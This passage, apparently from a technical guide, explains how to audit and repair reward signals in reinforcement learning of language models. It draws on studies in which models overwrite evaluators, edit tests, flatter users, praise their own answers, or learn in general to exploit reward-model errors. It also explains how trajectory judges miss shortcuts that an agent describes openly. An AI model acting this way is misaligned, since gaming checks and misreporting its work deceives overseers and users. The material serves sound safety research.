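Developers can have a language model write extra tests to close gaps in the existing ones, but those tests often reject correct code. In Rajan's audit, 105 model-written tests gave a clear result on the official fix, and 65 of them (61.9%) rejected it. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others required the opposite of the documented behaviour. *SWE-ABS* found new tests that required details specific to the official fix on 53 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and revised or removed those tests.

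Tests written by people can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found this flaw in at least 59.4% of them. It had chosen tasks on which models' results were inconsistent, so the figure doesn't apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a way to look for these false alarms without rerunning any agent. A model relaxes requirements in the tests that the task description doesn't contain, and the researchers regrade existing patches with the relaxed tests. They keep a relaxed test suite only if it still fails the unrepaired code and passes both the official fix and every patch that passed before. Weaker tests let more patches through even when the original tests were fair, so the researchers also relax the tests for tasks that seemed sound and compare the results.

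When tests reject correct solutions, honest work fails more often and interfering with the grader becomes more attractive. With the reward sizes in the test-overwriting experiments by Wong and colleagues, a monitor's J had to exceed the failure rate of honest attempts to remove the incentive to cheat. If a policy solves 60% of tasks and the tests accept every correct solution, J has to exceed 0.40. If the tests reject a quarter of correct solutions, only 45% of honest attempts pass, and J has to exceed 0.55.

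*SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for measuring how often a new test suite rejects correct patches and accepts incorrect ones. But the labels come from the official tests, so if a new suite rightly rejects a wrong patch that those tests accepted, the rejection will be counted as an error.

### Judges that read whole trajectories

A judge can detect an edited test file or a suspicious shortcut even when every test passes. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* tested judges on 517 trajectories, 249 of them clean. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the trajectories and software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a macro-F1 of 0.45 when given one trajectory at a time and 0.63 when given ten together.

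F1 combines precision and recall for one class:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for cheating trajectories and the F1 for clean ones. The paper calls this score a "detection rate", but a score of 0.45 doesn't mean that the judge caught 45% of cheats. On this mix of trajectories, flipping a coin would score about 0.50. A judge that never flagged clean work and caught one cheat in eight would score 0.45, although its J would be 0.125 and the coin flip's J would be zero. When it read trajectories one at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 behaved somewhat like this judge, with perfect precision but very low recall.

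The average can also hide a form of cheating that the judge never catches. Suppose a judge flags no clean trajectories and catches every cheat except those of one form, which makes up a tenth of the cheats. Its macro-F1 would be about 0.95, but its penalties would do nothing to discourage that form.

The study does report results by category, using a second score that measures whether the judge correctly named the type of cheat it detected. This score was mostly between 0.6 and 0.95 for cheats visible in the code's structure, such as edited tests. For cheats that require understanding of purpose or context, such as misuse of leaked information, it was between 0.0 and 0.4. These scores are averages over groups of different sizes, and they don't measure recall, because a judge can flag a cheat but misname it. They suggest where a judge may be weak, but an auditor still has to count detections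 for each type of cheat.

The researchers also read a sample of the judges' reasoning. Judges often passed a cheat because the user in the trajectory had accepted the result, or because the agent had been open about what it was doing. A policy could learn to exploit this by describing its shortcuts frankly. The judges also treated sham solutions as poor engineering rather than cheating. Adding another judge might not help much, since the three best judges agreed on 91% of trajectories.

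Judges identified types of cheat better when a larger share of the responses in a group were clean. A judge that compares responses to the same prompt may therefore work worst when most of those responses contain cheats.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it is given. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model was given the task, the agent's transcript and the final result, but no records of what happened on the host machine or how the grader produced the reward. It missed 65% of cheats and flagged 62.5% of clean trajectories, so J was about −0.28, though the sample was small and came from only 26 tasks. Wong and colleagues' judge caught most hacks, but it only had to detect one known loophole.

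### When a miss does no harm

Zhang also tested whether weak tests damage a model trained on them. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks, using the original tests for the reward in one version of the experiment and only the extra tests in the other. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the analysis for the main comparison before collecting the data. The weak tests would meet the criterion if the evidence ruled out an average loss of 1.5 percentage points or more on 292 tasks outside the training set.

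Training reward was 8.4 points higher with the weak tests. On the held-out tasks, which Zhang scored with extra tests, the models trained on strict tests did only 0.2 points better than those trained on weak tests, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests began at about 15% and stayed there. It didn't grow over 800 steps in two other small models either, though a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected in one of them.

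The policy had opportunities to learn the errors, because in 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, the extra tests reject every program that passed. Training therefore pushed towards those programs. But the errors had little in common. In the largest single source of false passes, all 55 programs with confirmed errors were different, and the untrained models already made many of the same kinds of mistake. An error that passes on one exercise probably doesn't help with the next, whereas the word "python" earned reward on every sum in the arithmetic experiments.

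Interfering with the grader is more dangerous because one method may work on every task. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite its evaluator. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of responses and solving 1.2% of problems. Early attempts can fail and become rarer before the policy finds a method that works, which happens most readily when it rarely earns reward honestly. That is another reason to label failed attempts. In a different experiment, though, only two of eight models learned to interfere with the grader through reinforcement learning alone.

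A miss is therefore more likely to be harmless if it depends on the details of one task and honest solutions can earn the same reward. Auditors can test the first condition by checking whether the same cause of wrongful acceptance recurs across tasks. They can also find weak test suites before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged tasks on which some passing programs failed the extra tests. During training, 46% of rewarded programs on the flagged tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others.

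Zhang's result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short exercises, so larger models working on long tasks may find more general tricks. The average could also hide harm on some kinds of task. On held-out tasks with weak original tests, training on strict tests gave a 1.6-point advantage in the first model but a 1.4-point disadvantage in the second. Even if the misses did not harm the models' ability, a developer who relied on the training reward would have overestimated their performance.

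### Results by form

The invented audit below covers 400 responses that cheat and 500 that don't. A response gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and the judge doesn't flag it, and 0 otherwise.

| Form | Responses | Failed tests | Flagged by judge | Penalised by either | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but wrong code | 240 | 210 | 18 | 216 | 90% (86–93%) |
| Fitted to visible tests | 80 | 44 | 36 | 60 | 75% (65–83%) |
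| Interference with the grader | 50 | 3 | 44 | 45 | 90% (79–96%) |
| Letter of the task only | 30 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 10% (3–26%) |
| **All forms** | **400** | **257** | **101** | **324** | **81% (77–85%)** |
| Clean | 500 | 25 | 17 | 40 | 8% (6–11%) |

The reward penalises solutions that meet only the letter of the task at about the same rate as clean ones, even though pooled recall (81%) and J (0.73) look acceptable. The row for these solutions has just 30 cases, so the auditor should collect more before giving an exact figure, but even the top of the interval is far below the pooled recall.

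The table also shows that the tests catch only 3 of the 50 cases of interference, so almost all the protection against that form of cheating comes from the judge. Without the judge, pooled recall would still be 64%, but recall on interference would fall to 6%.

Real responses may show several forms of cheating at once, as about 39% of cases did in the 517-trajectory benchmark. The auditor can count such a response in every row that applies, but only once in the total. The auditor should fix the list of forms before looking at the scores, because repeatedly dividing the sample will eventually produce a small group with low recall by chance.

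A correct solution earns 0.92 on average and a letter-only solution 0.90, so the policy gains little reward by choosing one over the other on tasks it can solve. On tasks it can't solve, an honest attempt earns 0.10. If these rates also hold on hard tasks, switching to letter-only solutions there would raise its average reward ninefold.

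## Measuring the detection rate again as the policy changes

A detection rate describes how a reward signal scores one policy's responses at one stage of training. Training makes penalised responses rarer, so the reward misses a growing share of the remaining cases of the unwanted behaviour. A recall of 80% measured before training may greatly overstate the recall a few hundred steps later, even if the reward has not changed.

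To measure the detection rate after the policy changes, the auditor has to sample new responses from the current policy and label them. A reward model with fixed parameters gives stored responses the same scores every time, so repeating the original test on them would give the same recall.

### How recall falls while the reward stays the same

Suppose a policy flatters users in two ways. It openly praises weak work, which the reward penalises 90% of the time, and it leaves out criticism the user needs, which the reward penalises 20% of the time. The false-alarm rate is 5%. The invented counts below are for 1,000 responses at the start and at two later checkpoints (saved versions of the policy).

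| Checkpoint | Open praise | Omitted criticism | Rate of flattery | Pooled recall | Responses penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 180 | 20 | 20% | 83% | 206 |
| Step 100 | 60 | 60 | 12% | 55% | 110 |
| Step 200 | 10 | 150 | 16% | 24% | 81 |

As in the earlier example with forms A and B, pooled recall falls only because the mix changes. At step 200 the reward penalises 9 of the 10 cases of open praise and 30 of the 150 omissions, for a pooled recall of 39/160, or 24%.

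A developer who watched only the number of penalties would think training was working, because the number fell from 206 to 81. The Rogan–Gladen formula, using the recall measured at the start of training, would estimate that 4% of responses at step 200 contain flattery, when the true rate is 16%.

The auditor can find out whether the mix or the detection has changed by applying the new recall on each form to the original mix. Here that gives 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.83, the original figure, so the whole fall comes from the change in mix. If recall on the two forms had dropped to 70% and 10%, the same calculation would give 0.64, and poorer detection would account for the fall from 0.83 to 0.64.

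Pooled recall can also fall when training succeeds. If each form had shrunk to 10 responses, pooled recall would be 55%, but only 2% of responses would be flattering. Each checkpoint therefore needs a measurement of how common each form is and how often the reward penalises it.

### Errors that become harder to detect

Recall on a single form can also fall if the policy's errors become more convincing. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. J can't exceed recall, so it was at most 0.17 on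 Qwen3-32B's answers.

The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes. The stronger ones tended to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it to a wrong answer.

This experiment compared different models, not one model at two stages of reinforcement learning, and a training run may improve a policy by much less than the difference between these models. Gupta and Joshi therefore only hypothesise that checkers with a reference answer get worse during training. The weak Python tests in Zhang's experiment did not get worse.

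The false alarm rate can change as well. According to Gupta and Joshi, a verifier in the study by Zhou and colleagues rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often work out their own solution for comparison, and that this solution is more often wrong on hard problems. A policy that starts to solve hard problems will therefore get more false alarms. If 30% of its correct answers came from the hardest quarter and the rest from the easiest, F would be about 15%.

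A reward that depends on the policy can quickly become less accurate. Some developers train without an answer key by rewarding whichever answer is most common in a group sampled from the policy. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the most common answer was right only 37% of the time at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because the wrong answers varied so much that few matched the most common one. When the policy settles on the same wrong answer each time, those answers do match, and they are rewarded. In another study, the accuracy of such a reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

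A judge's accuracy can change as hacks become more or less common, even if its recall (R) and false-alarm rate (F) stay the same. In the LeetCode experiments on test-overwriting, a language-model judge identified hacks with 67% accuracy in held-out data but only about 50% during training, though it still caught most hacks. We calculate that a judge with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 50% is 67% accurate when hacks make up 43% of responses and about 50% accurate when they are very rare, so a fall in the share of hacks could by itself explain the drop.

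The same experiments gave some signs that the policy was learning to evade the monitors. In runs where hacking became common, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps, but it changed little in the other runs. In one of the failed runs, the responses grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. The experimenters had too few runs to be sure of the cause, and a growing share of hacks would change accuracy even if the policy were not learning to evade the monitors.

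### Wrong credits from a weak judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a judge's errors through training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, and the judge decided which of the rubric's criteria each response met. Two runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and two used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

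Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions in its subject, and both the judge and a panel of three frontier models from different companies marked the answers. The researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the previous checkpoint, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
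|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

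The 39% and 65% are the shares of new credits that were wrong, so they are not miss rates. As real improvements run out, this share rises even if the judge is no worse at spotting unmet criteria. For example, if wrong credits stay at 64 while right ones fall from 100 to 34, the share rises from 39% to 65%. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Mahmoud and colleagues also report that the number of wrong credits increased.

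The mix of mistakes was similar throughout training and for both judges. About a third of the wrong credits went to responses that met only part of a criterion, another third to claims that the response had merely implied, and the rest to responses on the right topic that lacked the required claim. So the mix of misses doesn't always drift as it does in the flattery example, although the mistakes could have changed within these broad categories.

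A comparison before training would have understated the difference between the judges. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge wrongly credited about twice as many medical criteria as the strong judge (10.3% against 4.8% of all criteria) and 3.6 times as many science criteria. During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong judge. The two counts use slightly different definitions of a wrong credit, and each setting had only one run, so the ratio is approximate.

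### Biases added to a judge on purpose

In most training runs, nobody knows in advance what the judge will miss. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by building a flaw into the reward themselves. One judge scored responses against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found a particular feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on the sum. Because they recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the policy began to earn its reward from the bonus.

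The experiments covered four features on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. Exploitation counts as starting at the step when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature have each passed a threshold. The table gives the most common starting step across 12 pairs of thresholds.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Health questions |
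|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessings and similar phrases | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A fixed structure | Step 301 | Not exploited |

The bonus was the same size in every run, so its size can't explain the differences. The researchers compared how common each feature was among successful and unsuccessful responses in the first 60 steps. Features that were about equally common in both, or slightly more common in successful responses, spread by step 116. Self-praise, which was much more common in unsuccessful responses, took more than 450 steps. Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern with trigger words in arithmetic. An auditor could make this comparison before training to decide which known misses to watch first, though six runs with one small policy are weak evidence. Wang and colleagues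 suspect that the two unexploited features were too rare for the policy to find in the time available.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. In five of the six affected runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the fixed structure, which Qwen3-4B produced in only 66% of attempts even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

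The researchers then tested whether an auditor could find the problem without seeing the judge. The auditor, a language-model agent, had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from each step, but not to the two parts of the reward. It compared early responses with late ones, picked out a feature that might have changed, wrote programs to count it, and narrowed down the step at which it began to rise sharply. It flagged all six runs. The better of two versions came within 16 steps of the reference date in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth, where the feature had spread gradually.

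General-purpose coding agents also flagged all six runs but were usually less accurate about when the exploitation began. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately, missed three of the six. A single polite closing line looks harmless, and the pattern appears only when a reader compares many responses over time. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison measures the auditor's recall but not its false-alarm rate.

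### Running an audit at checkpoints

The auditor should choose the checkpoints before training starts, so that the results can't influence the choice. When exploitation spreads over about 100 steps, an audit every 200 steps could come after the behaviour has already taken over. Human labelling every 25 steps would be expensive. One compromise is to run an automatic grader every 25 steps and have people label responses every 100, or sooner if the automatic results change.

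At each checkpoint, the policy should answer a fixed set of held-out prompts and some new ones from the training data. The fixed set makes checkpoints easier to compare, and the new prompts may show tricks that work only in training. Labellers then read both penalised and unpenalised responses. At step 200 in the flattery example, they could read all 81 penalised responses and a random 200 of the 919 unpenalised ones. They would find about 26 misses among the 200, which implies about 119 among all 919. Estimated recall would be 25%, with a range of about 19% to 32%, so 281 labels would be more than enough to show that recall had fallen from 83%.

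Labellers should not know which checkpoint a response came from, or they may look harder for the behaviour in responses from late checkpoints. Wang and colleagues shuffled 120 responses from before, around and after the start of exploitation, and five of the paper's authors then labelled them without seeing the step or the reward. All five agreed on 71% of the responses, and at least three agreed on every one. Including some responses from earlier rounds also shows whether the labellers' standards have shifted.

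Between rounds of labelling, a second grader can score a sample of responses alongside the training reward. This second grader should be more accurate than the training grader, which usually makes it more expensive, and nobody should train on its scores. The two graders may use different scales, so the auditor tracks how the gap between their scores changes from its starting value. A constant gap may be harmless, as it was with Zhang's weak tests. If the training reward rises while the second grader's score stays level or falls, the policy is probably exploiting something.

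The gap is slow to reveal a rare form of the behaviour. The lowest threshold that Wang and colleagues used was an average gap of 0.08. With a bonus of 0.5, about 16% of responses must earn the bonus to produce a gap that large. A form that appeared in 2% of responses would widen the gap by only 0.01, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

The second grader may also miss the same faults as the first. In the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the trained policy with the original model. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original on 78.4%, because the trained policy's answers, though more complete, were less accurate, less relevant and much longer. The rubrics mostly listed things to include, so a grader that applied them perfectly would still have missed the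 decline. At least one comparison should therefore use neither the training rubric nor a model from the same family as the judge.

An unrelated benchmark can also be misleading. The policy that learned to praise its own answers scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored higher than the other policy, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluating model gave higher scores to the same features that training had rewarded.

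Where a panel is too expensive, the policy's probabilities may give a rough signal. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled ten responses to each question, and measured how likely the policy was to write those responses without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. It can suggest when to stop training, but it doesn't identify the behaviour that the judge is missing.

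### Searching for misses

Random sampling is a poor way to find forms of the target behaviour that the policy rarely produces. An automated search looks for them directly. One program generates responses, the reward scores them, and an independent check tests whether they show the behaviour. The search keeps those that show it and still score above a clean response to the same prompt.

The simplest version samples many responses to each prompt and labels the few with the highest scores. More elaborate versions use the reward to guide the writing of each response. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, start with a model trained to give bad answers. At each point in a response, the program chooses from that model's most likely next words or word fragments, partly by the reward model's scores, so that the result is bad, readable and highly rated. Starting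 with a good model and favouring low scores finds false alarms instead.

The researchers compared their method with random changes to the text and with editing a list of known attributes. Their method was clearly better at finding good answers with low scores. It did only about as well as the simpler methods at finding misses, which are bad answers with high scores, so an auditor might start with those simpler methods.

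A search selects cases because they are misses, so its success rate can't be used as a miss rate. Gupta and Joshi describe a search for short strings that make language-model judges accept wrong answers. The strings it found worked more than 90% of the time on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions worked 27.5–58% of the time on judges based on Llama and at most 23% of the time on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

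The search should continue during training, with the current policy as the generator. The auditor should start with responses that the training reward scores highly and the second grader rejects. If several share a feature, the auditor can check stored responses from earlier checkpoints to see when it appeared and whether it is spreading.

### Exploiting errors that training never rewarded

So far, each miss has spread because the policy happened to produce it and training rewarded it. A policy can also learn about a reward model's errors from documents, as in an experiment in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that described these errors as real, then trained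 it to exploit 47 of them.

The model also exploited the five errors held out of the second stage and new ones that the researchers introduced only at test time. The only thing the behaviours had in common was that the model had learned that reward models score them highly. The researchers concluded that it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly.

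Anthropic then gave the model to four teams who didn't know how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its training data traced its odd behaviour to the supposed errors, while the fourth, which didn't have the data, failed to. The company cautions against reading much into the comparison, since a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains the problem.

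If a model can learn to exploit errors in general, a known blind spot is a risk even when the policy has never been rewarded for using it. A low rate in early samples would then be less reassuring than the growth equations suggest, because the policy would not need to find the error by chance and build on it slowly. Published audits could add to this risk, because they list a reward's blind spots and the model in this experiment learned from that kind of document.

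However, the training was highly artificial. The researchers gave the model information about the errors and trained it to exploit most of them, whereas an ordinary policy may have little information about its reward and encounter only a few of its errors. The experiment shows that this kind of generalisation can happen, but not how often it happens in normal training or how many errors a model must learn to exploit first. An easy precaution is to include prompts for every known blind spot in each checkpoint audit, even those the policy has not yet exploited.

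## Deciding on the result, repairing the reward and auditing it again

An audit estimates J, with an interval, for each form of the target behaviour. For training to reduce the behaviour, J must exceed zero if the detector is the whole reward, or g/L if the behaviour also earns g in task reward and a flag deducts L. If the whole interval is above the required level for every form, the developer can start training and keep measuring at checkpoints. If the whole interval for any form is below that level, training will probably make that form more common. If an interval includes the required level, the auditor needs to label more cases to decide.

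In the invented audit of coding responses, the reward was always 0 or 1, so J had to exceed zero. The lower limit of its interval was at least 0.56 for wrong code, for answers fitted to visible tests and for interference with the grader. For solutions that met only the letter of the task, J was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.18. More labels would narrow that interval but wouldn't settle whether the reward penalises these solutions, because J depends on the prompt. On tasks that the policy can't solve, letter-only solutions earn 0.80 more on average than honest attempts, so J is −0.80. The auditor should therefore calculate J separately for prompts on which clean responses usually fail.

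### Choosing what to do

| Audit result for one form | Usual choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| J reliably above the required level | Train | J can fall as the policy changes |
| J reliably positive, but below g/L | Increase the penalty or add a grader | Clean responses lose more to false alarms |
| The behaviour earns no extra task reward, and false alarms are costly | Exclude flagged responses | Flags no longer push against the behaviour |
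| J near zero or negative on one group of prompts | Remove those prompts | The policy gets no practice on them |
| J near zero or negative on most prompts | Repair the reward | The repair may strengthen another bias |

Increasing the penalty, L, requires no new data. The auditor should set it using the lower limit of the interval for J. If g is 0.3 and J is estimated at 0.5, with an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, L has to exceed 0.6 according to the estimate, but 0.75 to be safe. If the lower limit is zero or less, no value of L is safe.

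A second grader can help where the first is weak. Suppose the reward flags 15% of cases of one form of the behaviour and 5% of clean responses, and a new monitor flags 60% and 2% respectively. If a flag from either one counts, recall is between 60% and 75% and the false-alarm rate is between 5% and 7%. The exact rates depend on how often both flag the same response, so the auditor has to measure the combination.

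Excluding a flagged response means leaving it out of the update. A false alarm wastes a good response but doesn't make it less likely. In the test-overwriting experiments of Wong and colleagues, exclusion preserved more coding ability than penalties did, but more runs learned to hack. Suppose the behaviour earns 0.3 more than a clean response, and the monitor catches 75% of cases and flags 5% of clean responses. With a penalty of 1, the behaviour earns 0.40 less than a clean response on average. With exclusion, the cases the monitor catches have no effect, and each case it misses still earns 0.3 more than a clean response. Exclusion can therefore slow the growth of a behaviour that earns extra task reward, here to roughly a quarter of its original speed, but can't reverse it.

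Removing prompts makes sense when the prompts are at fault, as with coding tasks whose tests accept wrong programs. It makes less sense for sycophancy towards users who claim expertise. A policy that never trains on such users gets no reward for agreeing with their errors, but it also never learns to correct them. If the reward fails on prompts that the policy needs, the developer has to repair the reward.

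### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues repaired reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, its activation vector, and a final component called the reward head turns that vector into a score. The repair changes the vector before it reaches the reward head:

1. Collect pairs of responses that differ in the unwanted preference. For hedging, these are the hedged and direct answers from the test described earlier. The researchers used about 500 questions from most datasets.
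2. Run both groups through the reward model and record the final-layer activation vector at the last token of each response.
3. Average the vectors in each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction, p.
4. For every new response, with activation vector h, replace h with h − α(p·h)p and pass the result to the reward head.

The product p·h measures how far the response lies along the direction p. With α = 1, the new vector has no component along p, so the reward head can no longer respond to that direction. To remove several biases, the researchers first make their directions perpendicular to each other.

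The table shows the results for hedging and length. The hedging figures are averages over four question sets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Verbose correct solution beats wrong solution | RewardBench 2 accuracy, all repairs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% → 64% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 85.4% → 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% → 70% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 79.8% → 77.9% |
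| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% → 60% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 89.4% → 88.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 69.8% → 68.1% |
| DeBERTa | 34% → 46% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 26.4% → 25.6% |

DeBERTa's large fall in the third column is in one sense a success, because its 83.7% came from preferring long answers. Without that preference, it performs close to chance.

The hedging results look better than they are, because the false-alarm rate also rose. On questions that Skywork-Llama-8B ranks correctly, it scored the hedged version of the correct answer above the direct one 2% of the time before the repair and 35% after it. By a rough calculation over all questions, J rose from about 0.02 to a little under 0.2. The repair removed most of the preference for directness but added only a modest ability to distinguish confident errors from confident correct answers.

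The repairs had little effect on general accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the repairs, 70.1% after the hedging repair, and 69.3% after either the length repair alone or all the repairs together. Fein and colleagues treat a loss as acceptable if it is reliably below five points. That is a loose standard, since about five points separate the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

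The repair strength, α, needs tuning for each reward model. In the test of whether preferred confidence labels track knowledge, full removal raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13. Half-strength removal left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged.

The same method failed for sycophancy. On grade-school mathematics, the AllenAI model favoured agreement with a wrong user on 76% of questions before the repair and 89% after it. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate fell from 37% to 16%, but the repair had reduced agreement in general, including agreement with correct suggestions. On questions the model got wrong without help, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 57% of the time before the repair and 17% after it.

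Another experiment suggests why. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate two kinds of response by their activations, removed the direction it used, and trained it again. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random response of one kind above a random response of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. For hedging in Skywork-Qwen-8B, AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.56, so a single direction accounted for most of the difference. For sycophancy, the classifier had to separate agreement with users who were wrong from agreement with users who were right. Its AUC started at only 0.49 to 0.77, so there was no clear direction to remove. An auditor can run this check before choosing the repair.

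### Retraining on discovered failures and gating the reward

A developer can also search for bad responses that the reward model scores highly and use them to retrain it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, used PPO to train an attacking policy to find responses the reward model overrates, then compared two ways of using them. In one version, they retrained the reward model on the attacker's responses. In the other, they left the reward model unchanged and trained a classifier, which we call the gate, to recognise such responses from the reward model's activations.

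The gate and the attacker train against each other, and the attacker earns more for responses that the gate accepts. For its negative examples, the gate mainly gets responses that outscore the human-preferred answer but whose activations don't resemble a real improvement. The researchers then freeze the gate and train a new policy on

gated reward = reward × Aᵞ

where A is the gate's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. The best value of γ was 2 for sycophancy and 3 for coding. At γ = 2, a response with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%.

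The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Rate of cheating on coding tests | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| Original reward model with gate | 36.4% | 18.4% | 78.6 |

Retraining prevented about 73% of the rise in sycophancy and 46% of the rise in cheating. The gate prevented about 93% and 73% of those rises, and it preserved helpfulness better. Beigi and colleagues say this is because a policy can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model. With either repair, both behaviours were still more common after training than before, so neither repair produced a reward that reduced them.

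On high-scoring responses, the gate's two error rates for sycophancy were 6.8% and 8.6%, which gives a J of about 0.85. The genuine responses in the researchers' main comparison of detectors came from the same pool as the gate's training examples, so the gate may make more errors on new responses. A gate trained on one behaviour may also work poorly on another. On coding responses, a gate trained on sycophancy had an AUC of only 0.58, and one trained on length had 0.55.

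Multiplying the reward by A² can raise the reward of a flagged response when its score is negative, as scores can be in many reward models. For example, a flagged response with a score of −2 and A² = 0.04 gets a gated score of −0.08. A developer would have to shift the scores above zero first, or subtract a penalty instead. Once the gate is part of the reward, the auditor needs a different detector to check the policy, because training may produce responses that the gate misses.

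### Giving the behaviour its own term

A reward model that outputs a single score doesn't show why one response scores higher than another. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward whose parts a developer can read and change. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items and used 89 of them. A language model scores each response on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The same model also ranked candidate responses using the constitution, and the researchers fitted the weights that best predicted those rankings.

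The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive when Gemma 3 12B did the ranking. The weight was near zero with Qwen3 14B and negative with GPT-OSS 20B. A judge's preferences therefore may not follow its written instructions. An auditor would need pairs or labelled responses to find this fault in an ordinary reward model, but here it was visible in the list of weights.

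The researchers tried two repairs. One replaced the fitted weight with a penalty they chose, and the other refitted all the weights without allowing positive weights on undesirable items. To test the penalty, they asked the trained models to rate the same text on a five-point scale after the user said they liked it and again after the user said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also shrank for arguments, a type of text left out of training. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader's sycophancy scores were imprecise. The constrained weights gave similar results overall.

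Constraining one weight to be zero or negative doesn't guarantee that the total reward falls. Suppose sycophancy has a weight of −0.5 and warmth +0.4. If a flattering answer scores 1 point higher on sycophancy and 1.5 points higher on warmth, its reward changes by −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1. A weight of zero also satisfies the constraint, but it only removes the direct incentive and adds no penalty. After either repair, the auditor still has to measure recall on the total reward.

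Gaebler and colleagues selected the highest-scoring response from a fixed set of candidates for each prompt, then fine-tuned the model on those responses. They did not test reinforcement learning, in which a policy has more opportunity to find responses that the rubric scores incorrectly.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

If an audit has estimated R and F, the developer can use them to adjust the update instead of changing the detector. Let r be 1 for an unpenalised response and 0 for a penalised one. In the notation used here, the backward correction of Cai and colleagues is

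corrected reward = (r − (1 − R)) / (R − F)

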